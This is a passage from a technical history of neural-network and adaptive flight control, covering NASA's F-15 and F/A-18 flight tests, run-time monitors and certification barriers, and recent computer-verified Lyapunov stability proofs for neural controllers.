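where Z combines the tracking error with its integral and rate of change, G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L is error-scaled leakage. (The minus sign is there because the controller subtracts the network's output.) Limits kept each weight within a fixed range. Dead zones stopped learning when errors were small, and the engineers set them at 120% of the errors they saw while flying a healthy aircraft fairly aggressively in the simulator.

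Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the network's weights stay bounded. Such proofs normally leave out delays, but the F-15 had a delay of four or five time steps, or 50 to 63 milliseconds, between the network and the flight computer.

### Disconnecting the network

*F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, shows that the designers put little trust in the network. The control laws ran on four redundant channels, while the network ran on a single computer with less thoroughly assured software. The worst case was a hardover, in which a fault suddenly drives a control surface as far as it will go and holds it there.

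The obvious protection, disconnecting the network when the aircraft exceeds some limit, can come too late or not at all. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) tested it in simulation in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. In a pitch hardover, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never disconnected the network because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

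They therefore added a floating limiter, which also monitored the network's command. The limiter kept a window around the command. The command could change at any rate inside the window, and the window drifted slowly to stay centered on it. This allowed large, slow corrections, such as retrimming an aircraft with a jammed surface. If the command ran into the edge of the window, the limiter held it to the window's drift speed, stopped the learning and started a timer. After a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll and yaw, it disconnected the network and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws. The simulated peak fell to about 2.3 g.

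In flight, the limiter caused no unnecessary disconnections during normal flying and a few during very aggressive flying. However, the engineers had set the window's drift speed separately for each type and size of failure. They could do this because they knew which failure they were about to switch on, which nobody would know in advance on an aircraft with real damage.

### Restoring a destabilized aircraft

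The canards made the F-15 less stable, so its computers moved them with the angle of attack to compensate. Engineers simulated damage by lowering the multiplier on this movement from its normal value of 1. Negative multipliers moved the canards the wrong way.

*Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth, 2008) reports the stability margins with and without the network. The gain margin here is how far the feedback loop's strength could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

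| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | not flown | 0.6 dB | not flown |

At a multiplier of −1.5, an 18% loss of gain would have destabilized the aircraft without the network, compared with a 44% loss with it. The network also brought the phase margin back above the usual requirement of 45 degrees, without being given any information about the fault. This is probably the program's best evidence that a learning controller can help a damaged aircraft.

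Bosworth calculated the margins partly from a model of the controller and partly from the aircraft's measured response as the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. The calculation required constant weights, so he fixed them at their average over the maneuver. The margins therefore describe a loop with frozen weights, which Kretchmar distinguished from a loop whose weights are still changing, as they were in flight.

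### The weights did not settle

Bosworth's most important finding came from repeating the stick maneuver at a multiplier of −1.5 without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model better than before, but the loop gain had risen and a resonance was appearing at about 15 radians per second. If the gain had kept rising, the controller could eventually have shaken the aircraft's structure.

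The table gives only the margin against too little gain, and the higher gain that improved those figures also reduced the margin against too much gain. With the plant dx/dt = x + u and a delay of 0.1 seconds, raising k from 3 to 10 cuts the further increase in gain that the loop can tolerate from a factor of 5 to a factor of about 1.5.

Nothing in the learning rule counteracted this. The rule responded to tracking error, and the controller had no measurement of its stability margin. Bosworth notes that the network would react to a shrinking margin only once the aircraft was oscillating. During the fast part of the maneuver, the aircraft couldn't follow the stick whatever the gain, so the error remained and the network kept responding to it. Pilots don't normally move the stick like that, but Bosworth thought gusts or abrupt maneuvers to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

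Burken and colleagues trace the rising gain to the choice of inputs. One input was the output of the PID feedback, which the controller calculated from the same error as the learning signal Z. The two usually had the same sign, so their product was usually positive and the weight tended to grow in one direction only. This is nearly the one-way rule of the scalar controller, dk/dt = gx². The delay also produced errors that no weight could remove. Those errors raised the gain, the higher gain caused oscillations, and the oscillations produced more error. The aircraft could then keep oscillating after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

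The leakage did not prevent this, and Burken and colleagues say that the design relied on weight limits and large dead zones to contain it. The Lyapunov proof also gives a bound on the weights, but it does not show whether the aircraft would fly well with the weights at that bound.

Bosworth suggested feeding the measured stability margin into the adaptation, or letting the reference model adapt too so that a damaged aircraft would no longer have to match the response of a healthy one.

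### Two pilots and a jammed tail surface

The other simulated failure froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pull on the stick then produced half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the pull produced more roll than pitch.

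Two test pilots flew close to another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, and a 7 means major deficiencies. These are the ratings for holding a precise position:

| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
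| Its trim position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees below trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees below trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A said that with the network on and the stabilator at 2 degrees below trim, the aircraft felt much like a healthy one. Pilot B ran into pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make the swings worse. In a harder task, tracking another aircraft through a 3 g turn with the stabilator again at 2 degrees below trim, pilot B's pitch rating for precise aiming went from 2.5 without the network to 6 with it.

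Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft to find the cause. Most of the odd roll response came from one weight in the pitch network, which fed roll information into pitch. The same weight usefully reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the roll response, and the learning rule could have produced one. But even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside that weight's dead zone, which was there to prevent drift, so the weight didn't adapt.

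Both pilots adapted too, apparently without noticing, by learning to push the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. Pilot A first rated precise flying with the frozen stabilator a 5 and complained of a "real huge" tendency to oscillate. A fault elsewhere in the control system ended that flight before pilot A could try the network. On a later flight, still without the network, pilot A rated the same failure a 3. Bomben and colleagues nevertheless credit the network with a marked improvement between pilot A's first rating and the later rating with the network. The pilot's own learning explains that improvement at least as well, since the rating without the network had improved by just as much.

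Bomben and colleagues' first controller had a high gain, which let it cope with the failures mostly without the network but risked setting off vibrations in the structure. When they lowered the gain, the controller relied more on the network, and the system needed a great deal of tuning in the simulator. They admit that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". Real sensor noise and turbulence did not disrupt the learning, and the aircraft handled as well as before when nothing had failed.

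### Repairing the F-15's learning rule

For the follow-up, Burken and colleagues removed the troublesome input and gave each network a single dead zone instead of one per input. The dead zone for roll was 2 degrees per second. They also slowed learning during large maneuvers (normalisation) and made all weights decay steadily (plain leakage). Adaptive control researchers had known both repairs since the 1980s.

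With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error during a banking maneuver was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or slightly worse with the old network, and 7 with the new one. For precise formation flying, the average rating was 4 without a network, 5 with the old one and 3 with the new one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive comparison would need more ratings, but the errors and the ratings both favor the new design.

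Some drift may have remained in the new version. When Larson and colleagues tested it in a simulator on a healthy aircraft, four weights in the yaw network grew throughout each run. The weights stayed small, and disconnecting the network caused only a slight jolt. The record doesn't show how large they would have grown on a longer flight.

### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

NASA next asked how much of this machinery an adaptive controller needs. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues (2011), in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, argue that a simpler controller is cheaper to verify and more likely to win acceptance from manufacturers and regulators. They flew three on a modified F/A-18, none of them a neural network:

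- The simplest had in effect one adjustable number each for pitch and roll.
- The next added normalisation and a damping term meant to prevent excessive adaptation.
- The most complex also estimated an unknown disturbance in each axis.

In the simulator, the simplest controller adapted too far when the pilot made rapid commands or when its one number couldn't represent the failure. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the loop went unstable. In flight, the controller gave modest improvements and caused no serious trouble.

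The trouble occurred with the second controller, despite its added protections. One test introduced a failure that made the F/A-18's natural resistance to rolling slightly negative. The adjustable number had reached the value that canceled this failure when the aircraft flew into the wingtip vortex of the aircraft ahead, which added a steady bias to the roll error. The learning rule multiplied the biased error by the roll rate, so each roll in one direction pushed the number the wrong way. The number went to zero, which brought the failure back, and about two seconds later it reached the opposite of its correct value, which doubled the failure's effect. A severe pilot-induced oscillation followed. Rohrs and colleagues had shown in simulation that a constant disturbance could push an adaptive gain toward instability. Hanson and colleagues recommend filtering out steady signals before they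 reach the learning rule.

Pilots rated the most complex controller at least as highly as the others with these failures, but it made the healthy aircraft handle worse. Its disturbance estimate reacted to the pilot's commands, which made the aircraft's response to the stick unpredictable. One pilot rated the controller 5 for quickly acquiring a target, although the tracking error in that task was only slightly larger than without adaptation.

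Tracking error was a poor guide to the pilot's rating in another test as well. When the aircraft had less resistance to pitching, the second controller brought one pilot's tracking error back to the level of a healthy aircraft. The pilot still rated the aircraft 5, compared with 2 for the healthy one, and said its nose moved in a figure eight.

*Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* (Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, 2011) tested the same controllers on failures that mixed pitch and roll. Extra complexity generally helped with these failures, and the most complex controller restored satisfactory handling when rolling the aircraft also pitched it. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) reports that the ten F/A-18 flights of 2011 achieved improvements similar to the F-15's with a much less complex controller. If that is right,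 most of the benefit on the F-15 came from adapting a few gains, and the benefit did not depend on using a neural network.

### A tailless aircraft, guided bombs and a rocket

Related methods had already flown on uncrewed vehicles. The X-36 was a remotely piloted, reduced-scale fighter with no tail. After its 31-flight research program ended in November 1997, the US Air Force paid Boeing to fly it with neural network software that compensated for damaged or faulty control surfaces. NASA counts two research flights with this software.

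Boeing engineers also flight-tested an adaptive autopilot on precision-guided bombs, which Sharma and Lavretsky described in 2006. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, was to use neural network adaptive control with ordinary integral action. A bomb is a much easier case than an airliner because it carries nobody, flies only once, and usually has too short a flight for slow drift to matter.

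The basic design of NASA's heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, includes an adaptive controller, which NASA tested on the F/A-18 in 2013. Unlike the F-15's network, this controller has a gain that rises with tracking error, falls when oscillations appear at suspicious frequencies, and is pulled by leakage back toward the value the designers chose. The X-15's autopilot had also set its gain by detecting oscillations. Miller reports that when vibrations were deliberately made unstable, the controller kept them to a harmless size. It also misidentified a pilot's vigorous steering as a vibration and reduced the gain just when the pilot needed more, so pilot and controller worked against each other.

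### Why certification was hard

Schaefer and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. Miller lists several barriers to production use, including that these controllers are difficult to verify and that little is known about how they fail.

Developers of airborne software normally follow the standard DO-178C, published in 2011, or its predecessor, DO-178B. They have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every condition in every decision in the code.

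The F-15's learning rule could easily pass much of this, because it is a few lines of fixed code and a handful of tests would execute every line. But the way the aircraft flies depends on the weights, which are not in the code. The pitch network alone had seven. Testing only ten values of each would take ten million combinations at every speed and altitude, and checking each combination with the weights frozen would still not cover what happens while they change.

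In a 2008 paper, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Stephen Jacklin of NASA found that such software had no agreed certification plan, no adequate tools for analyzing whether the learning was stable and converged, and no accepted measures of how well an adaptive controller performs outside normal conditions. The F-15 and F/A-18 flights illustrate the lack of accepted measures, since tracking error, frozen-weight margins and pilots' ratings sometimes gave conflicting results.

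Certification also conflicts with the main reason for using a learning controller, which is that it might handle a failure nobody specified. A certification test has to specify both the failure and the required response.

### Monitoring a controller that nobody can certify

One way around the problem is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the plant, but a run-time monitor switches to a simple, well-verified controller before the plant reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the simple controller, and makes no assumptions about the complex one.

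The monitor has to act early. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u again, with an actuator that can push no harder than 3. The simple controller can recover from any x between −3 and 3. Suppose the complex controller fails by pushing outward at full strength, and the switch takes T seconds. From a starting point x₀, the state reaches

(x₀ + 3)eᵀ − 3

before the simple controller takes over. This is below 3 only if x₀ was below 6e⁻ᵀ − 3. With a delay of a tenth of a second, the monitor must switch by x = 2.43. With half a second it must switch by x = 0.64, so the complex controller has little room to work in. Beyond about 0.69 seconds there is no safe place to switch. The F-15's first monitor acted too late in the same way.

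Choosing what to switch to is a harder problem. The F-15's failures existed only in its software, so disconnecting the research system gave the pilot a healthy aircraft with conventional controls. If a stabilator had really jammed, it would have stayed jammed after the switch. The learning controller is most useful when the simple controller can't control the aircraft, and switching to the simple controller then offers no protection. Simplex therefore works much better for a network that improves the performance of a healthy aircraft than for a network meant to rescue a damaged one.

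ASTM International adopted this idea in its aviation standard F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and later broadened to other aircraft. The standard describes how to use run-time monitors to bound the behavior of functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

### Frozen and learning networks

Regulators have since distinguished networks that stop learning before they enter service from networks that keep learning in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls the first kind "learned" and the second "learning". Engineers can assess a learned system during design and then keep that version fixed, but they would need to reassess the safety of a learning system as it changes.

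The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning similarly covers models trained before use and leaves learning during operation for later. In November 2025 the agency built on that guidance by proposing its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards, also limited the first version of their joint machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to models trained offline.

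A frozen network is still hard to certify, because someone has to show that it behaves properly between the tested points. But its weights are the same on every flight, so test results remain valid. NASA flew a frozen network in 1999. The network that flew in 2006 had weights that could change, and neither the FAA's roadmap nor the European guidance sets out a complete way to approve it.

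## Computer-checked stability for deep networks, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, researchers have developed programs that can check a network with fixed weights at every state in a region, not only at sample points as Yu and Annaswamy did in 1995. Researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function, and a program then either proves that this function decreases everywhere it should or finds a state where it doesn't.

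Three papers started this line of work. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues collected data from a simulated pendulum only inside a region they had already certified, and enlarged the region as their model improved. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause used a neural network as the Lyapunov function. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together and used an automated solver to find mistakes in the result.

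### Training against counterexamples

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a version of this method that later papers build on:

1. Choose a box of states around the target. Set up one network as the controller and another as the candidate Lyapunov function V.
2. Train both networks so that V falls from one time step to the next at a set of sampled states.
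3. Search the box for a state where V fails to fall.
4. Add that state to the training data, train again, and repeat the search.
5. When the search stops finding violations, run a verifier on the whole box.

V must also be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, but this needs no checking if the designer chooses a form for V that guarantees it. Yang and colleagues define V as the absolute difference between the network's output at x and its output at the target, plus a term that grows with distance from the target. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also uses networks that are positive by construction, so only the decrease of V remains to be proved.

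Chang and colleagues ran a computationally intensive solver every time they searched for violations. Yang and colleagues start from many random states and move each one in whichever direction makes the violation worse. This takes much less computation but can miss violations, which does no harm as long as the verifier makes the final check.

Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, including at states from which no controller could recover. They require this only where V is below some level ρ, and they check that a motion starting there cannot leave the box. In their simplest example, every motion that starts in a square converges to the center, but the older method could certify only the circle inside the square, which has 79% of its area. The change mattered far more for a simulated drone, where the search always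 found violations of the older requirement, making verification impossible.

### How a program checks infinitely many states

The controller u = −3 tanh(x) on the plant dx/dt = x + u is small enough to verify by hand. With V = x², the verifier has to show that x − 3 tanh x is negative for every x from just above 0 up to, say, 2.9. (Negative x follows by symmetry.)

A single calculation can cover every x between 1 and 2. In that interval x is at most 2 and tanh x is at least 0.762, so the expression is at most 2 − 2.285 = −0.285. Between 2 and 2.9, the same method gives an upper bound of 2.9 − 2.892 = 0.008. The expression is actually negative there, but this bound is too loose to prove it. Splitting the interval at 2.45 gives upper bounds of −0.44 and −0.06 for the two halves, which proves that the expression is negative on both.

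This method always fails near zero. For x between 0 and any small number δ, it gives a bound of δ − 0, which is positive however small δ is. Bounding tanh x with a straight line instead of a constant fixes this. Between 0 and 1, tanh x lies above the line 0.762x, so the expression is at most x − 2.285x = −1.285x, which is negative for every positive x in that range. Four pieces are then enough for the whole interval.

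The verifier α,β-CROWN automates these steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier encloses each operation in the network, the plant and V between straight-line bounds, combines these into a bound on the whole expression, and splits any piece of the box where the result is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The program can finish by proving the property, finding a violation, or reporting that it could do neither.

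Splitting also limits the method, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten pieces along each axis make a hundred pieces for two variables and a trillion for twelve. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up verification by using bounds on second and third derivatives, but still warns that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification intractable.

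Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reduce the number of pieces by training the networks to be easy to verify. The verifier computes its bounds with ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bound on a whole piece of the box instead of the value at a single state. During training, they split the pieces that still fail. For a drone with six state variables, the training set grew from 46,336 pieces to 29 million, and the verifier could start from those pieces instead of the whole box.

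Another way to split the box follows the structure of the network. Many deep networks use units that output max(0, z), which is zero up to a threshold and a straight line after it. Such a network is flat, like a facet of a cut gem, in each of a finite number of regions. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, list these regions and check them in parallel. A flat function takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope of V is constant within a region, which makes its decrease easier to check as well. They illustrate this with the plant

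dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

which is stable although no polynomial can serve as its Lyapunov function. A candidate network with eight units divides the box into sixteen regions. Ten of them contain violations, which go back into training.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying a Lyapunov function of this kind is co-NP-complete. Given a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions, an algorithm can quickly confirm that the candidate fails, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out fast verification of networks trained to be easy to verify.

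### The largest systems so far

The number of state variables has risen from two in the work of Chang and colleagues to eight. These results are all for simulated plants:

| Plant | Work | State variables | Volume of proven region | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | Li and colleagues (2025) | 4 | 306 | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane, all variables measured | Shi and colleagues | 6 | 54 | 49 seconds |
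| The same kind of drone, guided by lidar | Yang and colleagues | 8 | 0.0000000067 | 8.9 hours |
| The same lidar task | Shi and colleagues | 8 | 0.0000011 | 0.8 hours |

The volumes can be compared only between rows for the same task. The 0.8 hours excludes two hours of training. When the verifier started from the whole box, it had not finished after 12 hours.

The lidar task is the most realistic because the controller doesn't measure the whole state. It receives six distance readings with a range of 5 meters, and a third network, called an observer, estimates the state from them. The proof has to cover the errors in this estimate as well as the drone's motion, which raises the number of variables from four to eight. Yang and colleagues describe their result as the first formal guarantee for neural control from partial measurements. They also certified a pendulum controller that measures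 only the angle and uses a motor with a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

However, they assume that only the starting state and the initial estimate are uncertain, with exact lidar readings and no wind. The box is also small. The drone starts within 0.1 meters of the right height and tilts by at most 36 degrees. The region where Shi and colleagues proved stability fills only about a thousandth of the box.

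Comparing regions by volume exaggerates differences in their width when there are many variables. Shi and colleagues' region has 164 times the volume of the earlier one, but if the two have the same shape, it is only 1.9 times as wide in each of the eight directions. Likewise, a region with a thousandth of the box's volume and the same shape would be about 43% as wide as the box in each direction.

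Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report much larger regions, up to 150,000 times the volume that earlier methods achieved. That figure is for a drone with six variables, for which they searched for violations and found none, but could not complete a proof. Their full proofs stop at the four variables of the cart and pole. They work in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound products of V's slopes and the plant's rates of change, and straight lines bound products poorly. (Shi and colleagues verified a cart-and-pole controller in 2.7 seconds, but in discrete time and for a far smaller region.)

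Even the full proofs leave out a small set around the target, where the learned V may not decrease. They show that every motion starting in the large region enters the small set and stays there. This is ultimate boundedness, but unlike in most of the 1990s theorems, the computer gives the actual bound. For the six-variable drone, the proof took 58 hours and showed only that motions starting in a certain set never leave it.

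For a drone moving in three dimensions, a system with twelve variables, the search still found violations after long training, yet more than a million simulated flights all converged. Both results can hold because V can rise briefly during a flight that still converges. If the flights are a fair sample, they show with 95% confidence that fewer than about three starting points in a million fail. This is useful evidence, but it does not show where the failures might be.

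### Proofs with mistakes in them

Several early certificates turned out to be wrong. Li and colleagues found that neither Chang and colleagues nor Wang and Fazlyab, in a later paper, had ensured that the controller gives the right command at the target. If the command there is wrong, the target is not an equilibrium and the plant cannot settle at it. Yang and colleagues found that the verification code of Wu and colleagues (2023) had skipped parts of the box for a six-variable aircraft. With the code corrected, training no longer produced a controller that passed.

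One mistake was in setting up the problem and the other was in software; neither was in Lyapunov's theorem. A result reported as "verified" looks the same in both cases. Other researchers could find the mistakes because the published work included enough detail to repeat the check.

### Quadratic constraints return

Researchers have also returned to an older way of certifying networks, which bounds them instead of examining them piece by piece. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2021) combines this method with bounds that hold only near the target.

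The tanh controller shows why local bounds help. The usual sector bound allows γ, the ratio of tanh x to x, to be 0. The controller would then do nothing and the plant dx/dt = x + u would be unstable, so this bound can't prove stability. But when |x| is at most 2.9, γ is at least 0.34. The closed loop is dx/dt = (1 − 3γ)x, and 1 − 3γ is then negative, so x² falls whenever x is not 0. A state that starts in this interval therefore stays there, and the local bound continues to hold.

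When there are many units and state variables, a computer searches for a quadratic V, and the proven region is an ellipsoid. The method can handle more variables because it doesn't split the region into pieces, but like its 1990s predecessors it may fail to certify a network that is stable. Its main advantage is that the plant, which must otherwise be linear, can contain uncertain parts, such as an actuator lag known only within limits. These parts are described by the same kind of inequality.

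A controller with partial measurements usually needs memory, since one reading of an angle doesn't reveal how fast it is changing. Recurrent networks have memory because they feed some of their output back in at the next step. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, alternate between improving such a network by reinforcement learning and moving its weights to the nearest ones that pass the stability test. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, use a similar alternation to guarantee a stability margin against simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Flight control engineers would recognize this guarantee, which a proof for an exact model doesn't give.

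### Deep networks that keep learning

All the certificates above are for frozen weights. The 1990s approach of deriving the learning rule from a Lyapunov function has meanwhile reached deep networks. Patil, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov-Derived Control and Adaptive Update Laws for Inner and Outer Layer Weights of a Deep Neural Network*, adjust every layer while the controller runs. For the plant dx/dt = f(x) + u and a network N with weights θ, the core of such a rule is

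dθ/dt = g x ∂N/∂θ.

This is the earlier rule for output weights with the unit's output replaced by the derivative of the whole network, which backpropagation calculates.

As with Lewis and colleagues' single hidden layer, the derivative gives only a straight-line approximation, and depth makes it worse. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a weight whose ideal value is 2 and whose present value is 1.5. For an input of 1, the approximation is exact with one layer, but it gives 3.75 instead of 4 with two layers and 6.75 instead of 8 with three. Patil and colleagues add a feedback term that switches sign with the tracking error and is large enough to outweigh the approximation's error. They prove that the tracking error goes to zero, and they tested the design in simulation, but a real actuator can't switch sign infinitely fast.

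*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested a more cautious design on a real drone. The team trained a deep network on 12 minutes of flight data to represent the effects of wind. In flight, they kept the network fixed and adapted only the coefficients that combine its outputs. In a wind tunnel, the drone tracked its path in winds of up to 43.6 kilometers per hour, with much smaller errors than the standard adaptive controllers they compared it with. The stability proof is close to those of the early 1990s because the estimated wind effect is linear in the adapted coefficients, though a trained deep network replaces the grid of hand-placed units.

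L1 adaptive control deals with another old problem, that fast adaptation makes a loop sensitive to lag. It estimates the unknown effects quickly but passes the estimate through a filter before it reaches the actuator. Write the plant as

dx/dt = −2x + u + σ

where −2x is the desired behavior and σ is everything the designer doesn't know. If σ̂ is the estimate, a simple filter gives

du/dt = −ω(u + σ̂)

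and ω sets how quickly the controller may react. In the limit of instant estimation, σ̂ equals dx/dt + 2x − u. Substituting this and integrating gives

u = −ωx − 2ω∫x dt

apart from a constant. This is an ordinary controller with fixed gains. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with a delay of a tenth of a second, it is stable for ω between about 1.3 and 13. The tolerance for delay therefore depends on the filter, and faster estimation doesn't use it up.

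The same calculation suggests the objection that the adaptive controller is hardly adaptive when estimation is very fast. In *L1-Adaptive Control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) questioned on related grounds what the method gains over standard adaptive control. Still, L1 control has a better flight record than most competing methods. NASA flew an L1 controller in 2010 on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted scale model of a jet transport.

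Theory has also improved on leakage and projection, fixes from the 1980s that can leave a lasting error. Vernade and colleagues cite a recent design, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, that makes the remaining error as small as the designer likes even when the plant's parameters are very uncertain.

### Krstic's proposal: approximate a controller that already has a proof

In a 2023 lecture, published in 2024, Krstic suggested using the network instead to speed up existing methods of control design. Control theory has many methods that turn a model of the plant into a controller with a stability proof, but some of the calculations are too slow to repeat while the plant runs. Krstic would train a network to approximate such a calculation, so that the existing proof would have to allow for only a small error.

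The plant dx/dt = ax + u shows how this works. The gain k that minimizes the integral of x² + u² is

k = a + √(a² + 1)

and the loop becomes dx/dt = −√(a² + 1) x. Suppose a network takes a as input and outputs an approximate gain. The loop is stable if the error in the gain is below √(a² + 1), which is never less than 1. So any network whose error stays below 1 for every a in the permitted range is good enough, however it learned. The state also still goes all the way to zero, because an error in the gain multiplies x and disappears with it.

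If the network outputs the command u instead of the gain, its error may not be zero at x = 0. With a = 1, a constant error of 0.05 leaves x at about 0.035. Krstic proves corresponding theorems for much harder plants. A network that approximates the gains preserves exponential stability, while one that approximates the command leaves a small residual error and guarantees stability only from a bounded set of starting states. A larger network can reduce the error and enlarge the set.

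The harder plants are described by partial differential equations, and their state is a whole function, such as the density of traffic along a road. Calculating the gains for one of these plants requires solving another equation. For a heat-like process that is unstable without control, Krstic used a network with 76 million parameters, trained on 1,000 examples in five minutes. It produces a new set of gains in 25 microseconds, with an error of about 10%. According to Krstic, this is about a thousand times faster than solving the equation by ordinary numerical methods.

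This makes it practical to recalculate the gains continually as an adaptive controller updates its model. After about 10 seconds of Krstic's simulation, the estimate of the unknown function became good enough to stabilize the plant. Learning then stopped with the estimate still wrong, as in the scalar adaptive controller, but the theorem guarantees that the state goes to zero anyway.

The theorems require the network's error to stay below a limit for every plant in a stated class, and the limit gets tighter as the plants get more unstable. An engineer who wants the full guarantee therefore still has to bound the trained network's error for plants between the training examples.

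### Reinforcement learning with an adaptive inner loop

In a 2026 tutorial, Vernade and colleagues combine the two traditions. They test on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. They first train a policy with soft actor-critic, a modern descendant of the critic designs of the 1980s, and it learns to run after about 200,000 steps. They then freeze the policy and deploy it. Partway through deployment, they halve the friction in every joint, as lubrication might, and the runner's performance collapses.

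The gait is still right, but the torques are wrong for the new joints. In the combined design, the policy therefore outputs desired joint angles r, and a simple controller turns them into the motor command:

a = k₁r + k₂θ + k₃ dθ/dt

where θ is the actual angle. With fixed gains this does only slightly better than the original policy after the friction changes. An adaptive version compares each joint's motion with a linear reference model, which Vernade and colleagues fitted to 200,000 steps of normal running, and adjusts k₃. The runner then recovers most of its speed.

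They report what they had to change to make this work. The runner's feet hit the ground, which no linear model can reproduce, so the error from the reference model became too large to be informative. They replaced it with the error in predicting a single time step, and the guarantee from the linear theory no longer applies. They also had to make the adaptation extremely slow to avoid instability, and they limited the range of the gain.

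They changed the friction and adapted only k₃, the gain that compensates for it. The experiment therefore shows that the division of labor can work when the designer knows what kind of change to expect, as the F-15's engineers did when they set its limiter. A designer could instead keep training the policy, as the tutorial acknowledges, but Vernade and colleagues note that standard actor-critic updates can diverge.

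### What the verifier takes as given

A verifier proves a statement about the equations it receives. Most of these papers, including the one by Shi and colleagues, assume that the plant's equations are known. The hand-checked tanh controller is safe from any starting point up to 2.9 if the plant is dx/dt = x + u. If the true plant is dx/dt = 1.05x + u, a 5% error in one coefficient, the region of attraction ends at about 2.84. A motion that starts at 2.9 then diverges, so the certificate is false near its edge.

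An engineer who knows that the coefficient is between 0.95 and 1.05 can give the verifier that range and prove a slightly smaller region that holds for every value in it. Disturbances can be handled similarly. One condition in Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN requires V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at each step, apart from what the disturbance adds. If V shrinks by 10% and the disturbance adds at most 0.02, then once V is below 0.2 it stays there. But someone has to supply the bound of 0.02, and each uncertain coefficient or disturbance adds another dimension for the verifier to split.

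The proof also covers only the chosen region, so the guarantee no longer holds if a gust pushes the drone outside it. Eight variables are also few compared with what many robots sense. Yang and colleagues name camera images as a future goal, and even a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image contains 10,000 numbers.

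## Which results were forgotten and which were kept

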